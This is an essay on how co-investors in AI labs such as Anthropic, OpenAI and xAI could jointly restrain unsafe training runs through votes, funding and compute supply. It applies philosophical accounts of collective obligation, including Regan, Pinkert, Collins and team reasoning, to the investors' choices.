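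It is less clear what replaced these thresholds. The trust's share now has no expiry date, and Libnanews mentions that it has its own conditions for amendment but doesn't specify them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The limited votes of Class E would fit this reading, as would a report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* that employee shares would break ties on some corporate issues. But neither the class description nor that report lists changes to the trust among those issues, so Mowshowitz's reading is plausible but unconfirmed. If he is right, employees now have the role in overruling the trust that investors with preferred stock used to have.

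Investors may have had one last chance to use their votes. CNA reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' 50.1 per cent. If approval needed votes that the founders did not have, outside investors could have refused, or asked for binding safety tests in return. Some may not have expected the request, since PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) still listed founder control and the future of the trust as unknowns in the second quarter of 2026.

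### OpenAI, xAI and the search for a joint majority

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. According to Gioino, the Foundation appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that concern safety. The Foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares at the time of the change, so its control comes from its special right to appoint directors rather than the size of its stake.

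Microsoft had about 24 per cent of OpenAI in September 2026, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had about 13 per cent. They could not appoint any directors, even with the support of every other investor, but they might be able to block some changes to the charter. If their votes match their stakes, their combined 37 per cent can defeat any proposal that needs two thirds, which neither can do alone. But this depends on the voting terms of each class of shares and on which matters need two thirds. This report cannot document either for OpenAI, though it can for Anthropic's earlier charter. Since the board normally has to propose a charter change first, investors with only this power could stop the board from weakening a safeguard but could not add one.

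The Foundation is an organised body with a safety mandate, so it seems better placed than the investors to restrain OpenAI. Fried doubts that it would. He told Gioino that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, selected the current board, and nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on it. If the Foundation failed to act, the investors would have more reason to step in, but their votes would still not let them replace its directors.

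Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, mentions that SpaceX's recent listing "concentrated power with Musk" but gives no voting figures. If Musk has a majority of the votes, xAI's former investors and SpaceX's other shareholders cannot outvote him even together. Google and Meta also develop their models inside listed companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes.

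Younger labs may be closer to the invented example. Fried and Reiter observe that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to start companies, did not create a body like the trust or the Foundation. Ordinary investors in those companies might have joint control. Confirming this would require knowing how the votes are divided between founders and investors, and which decisions need investors' consent. It cannot be documented that outside investors together hold a majority of the general votes in any leading lab.

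### Refusing money

Investors without votes may still have leverage, most obviously by refusing to buy new shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, according to CNA. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists reported investments of $2 billion each in that round from the funds Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks. Each therefore supplied about 3 per cent of the money, and the three together only about 9 per cent.

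Withholding money is less effective than withholding votes. A newcomer can replace A if it refuses to fund the four-investor lab's next round, but nobody else can cast A's 28 per cent of the votes if it abstains. A boycott therefore needs nearly everyone who might buy the shares, including people who have never dealt with the lab. Schwenkenbecher requires a definite set of people for a joint duty, and the possible buyers of a famous company's shares are not such a set. Just before Anthropic's listing, Asianet Newsable reported talk among investors that buyers had asked for more shares than were on sale.

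Anthropic also had plenty of cash when it filed. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and it then sought up to $90.4 billion more. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need still more. A refusal by large investors could matter again within a few years, especially if its revenue is lower than expected.

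Pressure on a lab's funding can also weaken its safeguards. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure prevented it from listing at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask state attorneys general to modify the agreement behind its 2025 restructuring. Investors who withhold money over safety therefore need to say so clearly, or the lab may respond by offering them more control or better financial terms.

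Some investors pay in stages. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon has committed up to $20 billion beyond what it has already invested. Google committed up to $30 billion, and has met part of this by buying $10 billion of shares at the time of the listing. An investor could make each payment conditional on safety tests, but it would normally have to negotiate the condition before promising the money. If Amazon withheld a payment that was due, it could be in breach of contract. On these figures, Amazon and Google have at most $40 billion left to pay, less than a third of the cash Anthropic had before its listing.

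### Refusing computing power

The most direct leverage belongs to investors who also supply the lab's computers. Training a large model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a lab that cannot get them has to delay the run or make it smaller. GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, published Anthropic's announcement of several supply agreements. Amazon would provide up to five gigawatts of new capacity, Google and the chip designer Broadcom another five, and SpaceX would give Anthropic access to processors in its Colossus data centres. (A gigawatt measures the electrical power that the machines draw.)

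If Amazon withdrew its new capacity, Anthropic could still turn to Google and SpaceX, but if Google withdrew too, Anthropic would lose most of the capacity it gave figures for in the announcement. Amazon and Google may therefore have joint control over Anthropic's largest future training runs, even though they have no general vote. They would have less control over a run that Anthropic could do on machines it already has access to, and SpaceX or another supplier might replace some of the lost capacity.

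Suppliers may not be able to use this power at will. A contract that promises capacity for several years may let them suspend it only for reasons such as non-payment. To withhold capacity over safety, a supplier would need a safety condition in the contract or would have to wait until the lab asked for more. Suppliers also earn a great deal from the labs. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* reports that Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. If Amazon withheld capacity, it would risk some of that income as well as the value of its shares in Anthropic.

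Amazon's sacrifice would be large but probably bearable. Asianet Newsable puts Amazon's stake at between $135 billion and $150 billion, about 5 per cent of Amazon's own market value. If restraint halved Anthropic's share price, Amazon would lose around $70 billion on paper, or roughly 2.5 per cent of its market value, before any loss of cloud revenue. A small fund that had put most of its money into Anthropic would lose a far larger share of its assets. On views that weigh each party's sacrifice separately, Amazon would find it harder than such a fund to use its losses as an excuse.

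Cloud companies also help labs reach customers. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude is available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three could agree to sell a new model only after outside testers had cleared it. Anthropic could still train the model, use it internally and sell it directly.

Investors without contracts can still apply public pressure or sell their shares. After the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's ended its licence in Israel in 2021, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from its parent, Unilever. Unilever overrode the directors the next year. Gioino's account also includes boycotts, lawsuits and pressure from activist investors, so it is unclear how much the withdrawals contributed. At Meta, shareholders raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, but the company resisted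 them, according to The Straits Times. The public may also put pressure on a lab, but a founder with a secure majority can resist it for a long time.

### Stakes in rival labs

Several of these firms have an interest in more than one lab. Sostav reports that Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Microsoft also owns about 24 per cent of OpenAI. Google already owns part of Anthropic and develops its own Gemini models. SpaceX supplies computing power to Anthropic and owns xAI, which competes with it.

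| Firm | Interest in Anthropic | Interest in a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Buyer in the private sale; offers Claude on its cloud | About 24 per cent of OpenAI |
| Google | 13.7 per cent of the company; supplies computing power | Develops Gemini |
| SpaceX | Supplies computing power | Owns xAI |

Holding stakes in rival labs could make restraint easier. A lab's investors often fear that if it slows down, a rival will take its customers and train the same dangerous system anyway. An investor with stakes in both labs would lose less, because some of those customers would move to a company it also partly owns. It could also ask both labs to run the same safety tests. This might matter to Anthropic, since Mowshowitz reads its filing as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

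The same interests make an investor's motives harder to trust. If Google urged Anthropic to delay a model, Anthropic could reasonably suspect that Google wanted more time for Gemini. Co-investors might hesitate to join for the same reason, even if the safety evidence was good. Google would be more convincing if it accepted the same tests for its own models.

### Which investors belong to the group?

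Much of the money behind a lab comes from people who do not decide how the lab's shares are used. A pension fund, for example, may invest its members' savings with a venture capital firm that buys shares in the lab. Counting everyone involved as a co-investor would give the group millions of members who had never heard of one another, but counting only the largest shareholders might leave out people whose help is needed to restrain the lab.

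To identify who shares control, it seems best to ask who can decide how to use a particular form of leverage, since that is not always its legal owner. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can vote more than 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds. For a shareholder vote, the group therefore includes him rather than the funds. Amazon has no part in the general vote, but it belongs to the group that could withhold computing power.

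By this test, fund managers belong to the group if they vote the shares or decide whether to invest more, but their clients usually do not. Suppose B in the four-investor lab is a fund with a thousand clients. B still votes its 26 per cent as a single block, so asking the clients to coordinate with A would add nothing to what B can do. If B let each client direct part of its vote, the clients would become members and A could no longer reach a majority by persuading B alone.

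Clients can still have duties towards the lab's potential victims. A large pension fund might question its manager about the safety vote, or move its money if the answer was poor. But the pension fund's leverage is over the manager, so it belongs to a different group, made up of the manager's clients. A state investment fund that buys shares in a lab directly, as GIC did, is itself a co-investor.

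Index funds buy all the shares on a published list, so their managers cannot usually refuse to hold a particular company, but they can vote and speak to the board. They therefore belong to the group of investors who could restrain a lab by voting, but mostly not to the group who could do so by withholding money. The people who own units in an index fund usually cannot vote or speak to the board. Many will not know that they own part of a lab, much like the shepherds whom Petersson would not blame for failing to organise a revolution.

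Even those who do belong may have trouble finding one another. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were the only large outside shareholders that Anthropic disclosed, because it did not have to name most holders with less than 5 per cent. Venture funds can find each other more easily because the press reports their investments and announcements often name them together. The heads of Altimeter and Dragoneer could easily call each other, but someone who bought ten shares through a phone app has no practical way to contact the other buyers.

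### The levers compared

The table leaves aside public pressure, which anyone can apply, and assumes that the investors' contracts allow them to use the levers it lists.

| Lab | Lever | Who would have to join | Do they know each other, and can they communicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General shareholder vote while the founders have a majority for one side | No set of outside investors is enough | Large funds can; most public shareholders cannot |
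| Anthropic | General shareholder vote while the founders are deadlocked | Class A holders with most of the votes cast, if there is a quorum | Large funds can; most public shareholders cannot |
| Anthropic | Refusing a charter change that would harm Class N | Amazon and Google, or one of them with most of the other holders | Amazon and Google can |
| Anthropic | Refusing new capital | Nearly everyone willing to buy the shares | No, apart from the large funds |
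| Anthropic | Withholding staged payments | Amazon and Google, though Anthropic could manage without the money for some time | Yes |
| Anthropic | Withholding new computing power | At least Amazon and Google, and perhaps SpaceX | Yes, but Google and SpaceX also compete with Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Choosing directors | Only the Foundation can do this | The Foundation is already organised |
| OpenAI | Blocking a charter change that needs two thirds | Microsoft and SoftBank, if their votes match their stakes | Yes |
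| xAI | SpaceX shareholder vote | Probably no set of outside investors is enough | Large funds can; most public shareholders cannot |

Amazon and Google come closest to the position of A and B. They know each other, each is organised, and together they could probably slow Anthropic's largest training runs more than either could alone. Their power comes from supplying computers, so a theory of co-investors' duties that covered only votes would leave it out.

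## If no investor alone could restrain the lab, has any of them done wrong?

After an unsafe training run, each of the lab's investors could say, "Whatever I did, the outcome would have been the same." Shoppers and voters also use this no-difference defence. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, says it arises when enough people could avoid or reduce a serious harm by making a certain choice, but it doesn't seem that any one of them would make a difference by choosing that way.

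The defence is a particular problem for act consequentialism, the view that each person ought to do whatever has the best consequences. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that under this view an act is wrong only if it makes a difference, so an investor whose vote could not have changed anything seems to have done nothing wrong. If A had promised its clients that it would vote for safety, abstaining would break that promise whatever the result, but most investors have made no such promise.

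### A and B before the vote

Suppose C and D abstain, so the safety condition passes only if A and B both vote for it. Preventing the unsafe run is worth 10, counting everyone's interests. An investor who votes yes loses 2, in staff time and a quarrel with the founders, even if the condition fails. The table shows the total value of each combination of A's and B's votes.

| | B acts | B does not act |
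|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 6 | −2 |
| **A does not act** | −2 | 0 |

If B does not act, A produces −2 by acting and 0 by abstaining, so A does best to abstain. The same is true of B if A does not act. When neither acts, each has made the best choice given the other's, but together they produce 0 when they could have produced 6. Selfishness doesn't explain this failure, because the table would be the same for two investors who cared only about the total.

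Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, makes the same point with two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, both have satisfied act consequentialism, which Regan calls act-utilitarianism, although the result is 4 units worse than the best they could have achieved together. By this standard, every member of a group acts rightly whenever the group achieves the best result it can, but they can also all act rightly when it doesn't.

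Regan accepts that it is in some sense obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push, but he denies that act consequentialism explains why. Under act consequentialism, what Whiff should do depends on what Poof does, and if Poof doesn't push, Whiff shouldn't push either.

### What A has to believe

So far A has known what B will do, but usually A would have to guess. Let *p* be the probability that B votes yes. If A votes yes, the expected total is 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 2. If A abstains, it is −2*p*. Voting yes is therefore better when 8*p* − 2 is greater than −2*p*, or when *p* is above one in five. This is because A's vote lowers the total by 2 whatever B does, and adds 10 if B also votes yes.

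A can therefore have good reason to vote yes even if it expects to fail. If it thinks there is one chance in four that B will act, it should vote for the condition, even though it will probably spend 2 for nothing. The threshold also falls as the harm grows. If preventing the run were worth 1,000 and voting still cost 2, a chance above one in 500 would be enough. Investors who face a possible catastrophe and can vote at little cost could rarely be sure enough that the others won't act to rely on the no-difference defence.

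Kagan's own solution is of this kind. According to *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert 2015), Kagan judges people who don't know whether they will make a difference by the expected consequences of their actions. If they know that they will make none, he accepts that they all act rightly, but he considers such cases rare and unrealistic. Pinkert disagrees, giving the example of an arms dealer who knows that a rich warlord will buy the same number of weapons whether or not that dealer sells to him. An investor could similarly know that it would make no difference if, for example, B had announced that it would never vote against the founders.

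A's certainty that B will abstain is not enough to clear A of wrongdoing, since B might have acted if A had acted first. Suppose the investors vote openly and in turn, and B would have followed A's lead. A's abstention then made the outcome worse by 6, so it was wrong by the ordinary consequentialist standard. Pinkert points out that, under act consequentialism, both parties can abstain without acting wrongly only if both are uncooperative, meaning that each would abstain even if the other acted. If A would have joined B but B would not have joined A, only B acted wrongly, because B could have had A's help.

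### What if everyone did that?

A common answer to the no-difference defence is that people should do whatever would be best if everyone did it. On this principle, A and B both act wrongly by abstaining. But the principle also requires A to vote yes when A is certain that B will not, even though A's vote would then lower the total from 0 to −2.

The waste is more serious in an example of Pinkert's. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river, and the pollution from either is enough to kill all the fish. If only one of them switches to clean production, that factory goes out of business, its 100 workers lose their livelihoods, and the fish die anyway. If both switch, both factories survive, and so does a fishing community of 100 people. Pinkert calls it reckless to require Ann to switch when she knows that Ben will not. We could add an exception for hopeless cases, but it would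 cover both Ann and Ben, so neither would have done anything wrong.

### Finding the willing

Regan wanted a theory that would be good for each person to follow individually and for everyone to follow together. He called a theory "adaptable" if the people who satisfy it, however many they are, always produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

He argues that no theory can be adaptable if its requirements concern only which act each person performs. The table for A and B shows why. If B ignores the theory and abstains, an adaptable theory must require A to abstain too, since 0 is better than −2. It must likewise require B to abstain if A does. Both can therefore satisfy the theory by abstaining, without producing the best result they could together.

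Regan therefore makes a procedure part of what morality requires. Under his "co-operative utilitarianism", each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate. It then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group will behave. If B is willing, A and B both vote yes. If B is unwilling, A is in a group of one, and its best plan is to abstain. A has then done nothing wrong, provided it really looked for a partner, and the fault is B's. If neither investor looked for a partner before the vote, both are at fault for that failure.

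Pinkert objects that A cannot identify cooperators just by thinking, and has to approach B with a proposal and ask. If A and B must vote at the same moment and have had no chance to talk, they cannot carry out Regan's first step. We could relax the theory so that it no longer requires the impossible, but then A and B could both satisfy it by abstaining. This is a gap in the theory, but perhaps it doesn't matter much for investors who can talk before they vote.

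### What the pair does

Perhaps A and B have acted wrongly together even though neither has acted wrongly individually. Frank Jackson defended a view of this kind in his 1987 essay *Group Morality*, where he argued that a group's action can be wrong even if each member's part in it is right. On this view, A should abstain if B will not act, since acting alone would only waste 2. But A and B still act wrongly as a group, because together they could have produced 6.

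In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit claimed that it was a mistake to ignore the effects of what we do together. He withdrew the claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he defended act consequentialism and wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects". Pinkert nevertheless cites the draft, along with a 1977 paper by Betsy Postow, as an early source of the idea that two people can act wrongly together while each acts rightly. The two ideas are consistent if we can judge each person's act without mentioning the group, and then judge the group's conduct separately.

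It is unclear how much this helps the people at risk, who could accuse the pair of wrongdoing but not A or B individually. One could reply that the members share in the pair's fault. Pinkert thinks this goes too far, because if A was ready to vote yes and only B was unwilling, A would share in the fault because of B's attitude, which A could do nothing about.

He also doubts that just any collection of people can have obligations. Even if A and B can, the objection about a willing A remains, and to answer it we have to distinguish willing from unwilling members. Pinkert thinks that once we do, we may as well criticise the unwillingness directly.

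### Being ready to act

Pinkert's own proposal keeps act consequentialism and adds a requirement he calls "modal robustness". Act consequentialism requires an agent to produce the best result it can as things are. Modal robustness also requires that the agent would have produced the best result it could whatever the others had done.

Suppose neither A nor B would have voted yes even if the other had. Each was right to abstain but falls short of the added requirement, because it would have let the condition fail when its vote could have passed it. If B will not vote yes but A would have joined it, A may abstain without fault. Pinkert treats B's fault as a defect of character rather than as grounds for blame, since an agent that cared properly about the people at risk would help them when it had the chance.

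Pinkert also proves that when people know the relevant facts and needlessly fail to achieve the best result, at least one of them is always at fault under his principle. Suppose there are two investors, A and B. If A could have done better than abstain, A acted wrongly. If it could not, that was because B would not have joined in, so B was uncooperative. For larger groups, Pinkert supposes that one member had done its part in the best plan and asks why the others would still have failed. He repeats this with fewer and fewer people until he reaches someone at fault.

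The proof works only if each person can respond to what the others actually do. Suppose A and B vote simultaneously, and A correctly infers from B's record that B will abstain. If B had voted yes instead, A would not have known in time to respond. A could have been sure of matching a yes vote only by voting yes itself, and that vote would have been wasted because B abstained. Pinkert accepts that neither investor is at fault under his principle if they had no earlier chance to coordinate. If they could have talked, however, the best thing each could have done was to give the other confidence that it would vote yes, and at least one of them failed to do so.

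Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, reject Pinkert's solution because its two demands can conflict. They imagine a man who will kill twenty children unless you kill one of them. Killing the child produces the best result, but it might harden you so much that you would act badly on many other occasions. If so, you cannot both do what is best and keep the character Pinkert requires. More ordinary conflicts arise whenever someone must choose between spending time on useful work and on self-improvement.

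They also think the factory example leaves out how Ann and Ben became unwilling. If Ann did something wrong that made her unwilling, act consequentialism can already condemn that earlier act. If her unwillingness had good enough effects in the long run, there is nothing to condemn. She might argue that her unwillingness did no harm because Ben was unwilling anyway, but Ben's excuse would have to depend on hers, which makes the reasoning circular.

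This advice is useful for judging real investors. Suppose A can't support B because it promised the founders its votes in return for cheap shares. Even if the no-difference defence covers A's abstention, it may not cover the promise. The advice is less useful when nobody decided to be unwilling. For example, a fund may have voted with the founders for years out of habit. Pinkert's explanation, that the fund doesn't care enough about the danger, then seems closer to the truth.

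### Reasoning as a team

Blomberg and Petersson (2024), in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, trace the problem to the question each party asks. In their main example, Agnetha and Benny approach a burning building from opposite sides and cannot communicate. They will save two children if both go to one room, one child if both go to the other, and nobody if they separate. They can settle on the better option only by asking "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?", as in the ballot with a strong and a weak safety condition.

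The table for A and B has the same structure, with one good combination, one poorer one, and two that are worse than either. Blomberg and Petersson object to the idea that A could solve it alone by assuming an even chance that B will vote yes. On that assumption, A would vote yes, because the chance is well above the one-in-five threshold, and B could reason in the same way. But they argue that if A knows B is reasoning like this, A should be sure that B will vote yes, which contradicts the even chance A started from.

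In team reasoning, a person looks at the choice from the group's point of view, works out the best combination of actions and then does their part in it. The late game theorist Michael Bacharach thought that people do not choose to adopt this point of view, but that features of a situation prompt it, such as a strong dependence on one another. Blomberg and Petersson hold that several agents have an obligation together if three conditions hold:

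- The action would bring about the morally best result available.
- They are able to do it together in the circumstances.
- Each is capable, in that situation, of taking the group's point of view, reasoning about what the group ought to do and recognising the action as an option.

A and B need only be able to restrain the lab together to share a duty to do so, even if B is unwilling to act. Suppose Agnetha and Benny each know that the other is too weak-willed to help. Blomberg and Petersson say that neither has a duty to run to the room with two children, since it would be pointless, but that together they are still obliged to save the two and are to blame if they don't. A may therefore abstain once it is clear that B will not vote yes, although A may first have to try to persuade B if there is a reasonable chance of success. If A votes yes and B stays away, they have done wrong together,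 although A has done nothing wrong individually.

A could complain that this gives little guidance. Blomberg and Petersson accept that what an individual should do and what the group should do can have different answers, and that there is no neutral standpoint for choosing between them. Suppose two neighbours cannot talk to each other, and each can either save one child alone or help the other save three. If morality lets people give extra weight to rescues they carry out themselves, each is permitted to save the one child. But as a pair, they ought to save the three. There is then no final answer to whether one of them may save the one child instead.

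Kirk Ludwig replies in *Collective Obligations and the Moral Hi-Lo Game* that the members' own obligations to do their parts can explain the group's obligation. If he is right, A and B can have an obligation together without a separate group standpoint that competes with their own.

When two investors can talk before the vote, Regan and Pinkert give more useful answers because they identify which investor fell short. An investor has no good excuse if it would have refused to join the other or never tried to find out whether the other was willing. Team reasoning and Schwenkenbecher's joint duties both support a further complaint against the two investors together.

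### When more investors take part than the outcome requires

The safety condition needs both A and B, so A's vote is useless without B's. The no-difference defence also comes up when a harm is overdetermined, meaning that more parties contribute to it than it requires. Suppose the condition is already in the charter, the founders need two thirds of the votes to remove it, and all four investors vote with them. The removal would still pass if any one investor switched sides, since even without A's votes it would have 72 per cent in favour.

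A's and B's abstentions in the earlier case also overdetermine the failure, since either alone would have defeated the condition. The important difference is what A gives up by changing its conduct. In the earlier case, voting yes alone would have left A worse off by 2 and achieved nothing, so A had reason to look for a partner first. If voting against the removal leaves A no worse off than voting for it, A needs no assurance from anyone. The threshold falls to zero, so any chance that another investor will also refuse is reason enough. Even if A is certain that the removal will pass, it can decline to contribute to the harm without making anyone worse off.

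Too many people can also contribute to a good result. If A and B are certain to pass the safety condition, a yes vote from C would only add another cost of 2 and reduce the total from 6 to 4. Some consequentialists would instead give each participant an equal share of the credit, which would be 3⅓ for C and would justify its vote. Regan shows that this method misfires in both directions. Suppose a project needs sixty people, and anyone who stays out can do something else worth 1:

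- **Too many people:** The project is worth 110, and ninety-nine people have already joined. The hundredth would get credit for 1.1, so the method tells them to join, although the project already has thirty-nine people to spare.
- **One person short:** The project is worth 50, and fifty-nine people have joined. The sixtieth would get credit for less than 1, so the method tells them to stay out, although joining would secure all 50.

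Refusing to fund a lab is often closer to Pinkert's example of the arms trade than to the vote, because another buyer can take A's place. Pinkert says that a dealer who would be replaced in this way does not act wrongly by offering weapons, but ought to be someone who would stop if enough of the others did. The dealer should also let the others know this, perhaps through a conditional pledge, though the simplest way is to stop selling now. He admits this part of his argument is sketchy, and that such a gesture may do more harm than good if it is expensive and nobody else is interested. By the same reasoning, A's refusal to buy shares would mainly be a message to other investors, and they would get the message only if A told them why it was refusing.

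## What must each investor do before the others agree, and after they refuse?

An investor willing to restrain the lab has to ask the others to join, and they may refuse. Philosophers disagree about whether an unorganised group can have a duty, but they mostly agree that each member has duties of its own, both before the others join and after they refuse.

### Before anyone has agreed

A collectivisation duty is an individual's duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. The idea comes from Collins's *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties*. *Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) retells Collins's example of beachgoers who can reach a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. Collins thinks each beachgoer must first help devise a way to coordinate. They become a group that can have a duty to save the swimmer only once they have a way to coordinate.

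Collins's later Coordination Principle, which tells people to respond to one another, works in much the same way. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, notes that people can also satisfy it by expressing willingness to respond. For Collins, A is responsive to B if it acts on B with the aim of getting B to respond to the reasons or duties that A thinks B has. For example, A would be responsive if it sent B an alarming test report and asked what B intended to do, but not if it voted yes without a word to anyone, even if that vote was right.

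The resulting group can be very simple. Björnsson notes that when people talk until they agree, they can accept the conversation as their procedure just by taking part. So even on her strict view, a single call on which A and B agree to decide together could be enough to give them a collective duty.

The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith also denies that unorganised groups have obligations. She thinks people who want more joint action can either become more responsive to one another or build organised groups. She illustrates responsiveness with a student who sees others painting signs for a protest and, unprompted, starts attaching the signs to poles. Responsiveness works when everybody shares an aim and can see what to do. Lawford-Smith considers organisation slightly more reliable, because roles are sometimes complicated and it is not always obvious that anything has gone wrong.

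Responsiveness may be enough once a well-drafted safety condition is on the ballot, since each of the four investors only has to vote yes. Before that, somebody has to choose the testers, settle the wording and decide how large a training run is too large, and responsive investors could easily each draft a different condition.

Hindriks (2019), in *The Duty to Join Forces*, considers harms that nobody can prevent alone but several people could prevent together. He argues that in many such cases each person has a duty to approach others, convince them to contribute and then make a coordinated effort. A's first duty is therefore to persuade B, C and D to help, rather than to stop the training run. Hindriks thinks that once A has mobilised enough of them, they have a collective obligation to prevent the harm.

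In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* (2022), Hindriks limits such duties to cases where the prospect of success is good enough and the individual can raise the probability of success to an appropriate extent. He also holds that someone can have a duty either to contribute or to get others to contribute. This suits D, which has only 11 per cent of the votes and might achieve more by winning over B than by voting.

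Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents*, derives the early steps from the joint duty itself. In her account, everyone who shares a collective obligation has contributory duties to establish and promote the joint effort, including people who turn out not to need to act. Under majority rule, the lab is a case of what she calls wide joint necessity, where there are more people than the task needs. If A and B pass the condition, C and D need not vote for it, but they still had to make themselves available. Under the two-thirds rule, A, B and C are in a case of strict joint necessity, where success takes every available person, because the condition fails if any one of them doesn't vote for it.

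Igneski (2020), in *Collective Duties of Beneficence*, likewise holds that the group's duty explains and grounds the duties of its members. Collins and Lawford-Smith ground members' duties in the good that people could do if they organised. An investor should call the others on either view, so it doesn't need to settle this dispute first.

The dispute matters more after a failure. If the four investors never organise and people come to harm, Lawford-Smith can fault each of them for not signalling or persuading. But she accepts that she cannot call the harm avoidable, because on her view no agent had control over it. She admits that this is unsatisfying, but says that doesn't justify saying something false.

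### From the first call to the vote

Taken together, these accounts suggest a sequence for a single investor such as A:

1. A finds out how strong the evidence of danger is, how many votes the condition needs and what the other investors intend.
2. It tells them that it is willing to vote for the condition if enough of them will.
3. It proposes a definite plan, with a draft of the condition, a choice of testers and a date.
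4. It commits itself to the plan, provided that enough others commit themselves too.
5. It votes as it promised and makes sure that the others know when and how to do the same.

The third step is easy to neglect. Lawford-Smith concedes that people who are all willing can still fail because they disagree about the aim, the roles or who should lead. She thinks success is more likely when people are flexible and structures already exist. The four investors already have a ballot and a fixed voting rule, so they have less to settle than strangers on a beach.

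Aas doubts that trying to organise others can be a duty when everyone is lazy. If no beachgoer is going to act, none of them can expect to accomplish anything by trying to organise the rest. Lawford-Smith has two replies to this kind of worry. The first is that a person can signal willingness alone, unlike forming a human chain. The second is that signalling takes little effort, sometimes only a nod in answer to a raised eyebrow, so it needs very little justification.

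A letter to B can be worth sending even if it will probably fail. In the earlier example, the result is worth 6 more if A and B both vote yes than if both abstain. Suppose the letter costs A 0.1 in staff time. It is then worth sending if it has more than a one-in-sixty chance of getting both to vote yes instead of abstaining. Drafting a condition and hiring testers cost more, so A can reasonably wait for some sign of interest first.

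Lawford-Smith allows exceptions to the duty to signal, such as for a prisoner in a labour camp who would be shot for signalling. An investor faces nothing so drastic, but a small fund might lose its place in the lab's next funding round if the founders heard that it was recruiting allies. It could reduce that risk by first approaching one investor it trusts.

### Who should go first?

Schulz (2023) argues in *So What's My Part?* that a collective duty almost never settles who has to do what. He imagines a student climate society that ought to organise a protest. The protest needs permits, publicity and a banner, but the society's duty doesn't determine which of these jobs a member called Aisha has to do. We need a further moral premise about how to share out the work, which Schulz calls a distributive scheme.

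Schulz compares dividing a collective duty to dividing a birthday cake. The guests could take equal slices, give the hungriest guest the largest slice, make sure everyone gets some, or draw lots. He does not say which scheme is right for duties, but he points out that an organisation may have assigned them in advance, as a lifeboat crew does when it gives each member a position. The co-investors have no such arrangement.

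Suppose independent tests and legal advice will cost the four investors $1 million. Equal shares would be $250,000 each. If they divide the bill in proportion to their votes, A pays about $329,000, B $306,000, C $235,000 and D $129,000. The proportional split seems fair if votes roughly match what each investor stands to gain from the lab. It would be harder to defend if D were a giant technology company with a small holding and A were a fund with few other assets.

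The first call is a different kind of burden because only one investor has to make it. It makes sense to give the job to whoever is most likely to succeed and has the least to lose by trying. A and B have an advantage, since each needs only one partner to reach a majority, while C and D each need two. Larger investors can also usually withstand a quarrel with the founders better.

But if D alone has seen the test report, D has to speak first, because nobody else knows there is anything to discuss. D might also be the investor the other three trust. Gendreau explains that a group organising a rescue at the beach might ask a poor swimmer to call the emergency services. Similarly, an investor with few votes can be the right one to bring the others together.

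The smaller investors can't wait for A indefinitely. If only the best-placed investor had to act, A and B could each decide that the other was better placed, and nobody would call. A sensible rule is that the best-placed investor moves first, but any investor that knows of the danger steps in if nobody has acted within a few days.

An investor's past conduct may also matter. Kahn argues that people whose separate acts add up to a harm have a duty to collectivise so that they stop contributing to it, whereas Collins's duty applies to people who are merely able to help. On Kahn's view, an investor whose money paid for the lab's computers might have a reason to organise that someone who bought shares from a departing employee lacks. Kahn's view fits this case imperfectly, because it concerns harms that result from uncoordinated acts, and a lab plans its training runs.

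### A conditional pledge

Willing investors may still hesitate to commit, because a yes vote that nobody joins is wasted, as in the earlier payoff table for A and B. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that individuals have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate, so that together they can do more good than the sum of what each could do alone.

Simple conditional willingness may produce no action even when everyone has it, a point Aas credits to the philosopher Robert Goodin. If A says "I'll vote yes if B does" and B says "I'll vote yes if A does", both can keep their word by abstaining. Each also has to be willing to act because the other is conditionally willing, without waiting for the other to act first.

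A written pledge can achieve this by making each investor's commitment depend on who has signed rather than who has voted. Each signer promises to vote for the safety condition only if the signers together hold more than 50 per cent of the votes. C and D sign first, but they hold 31 per cent between them, so neither has to do anything yet. When A signs, the total reaches 59 per cent and all three must vote yes.

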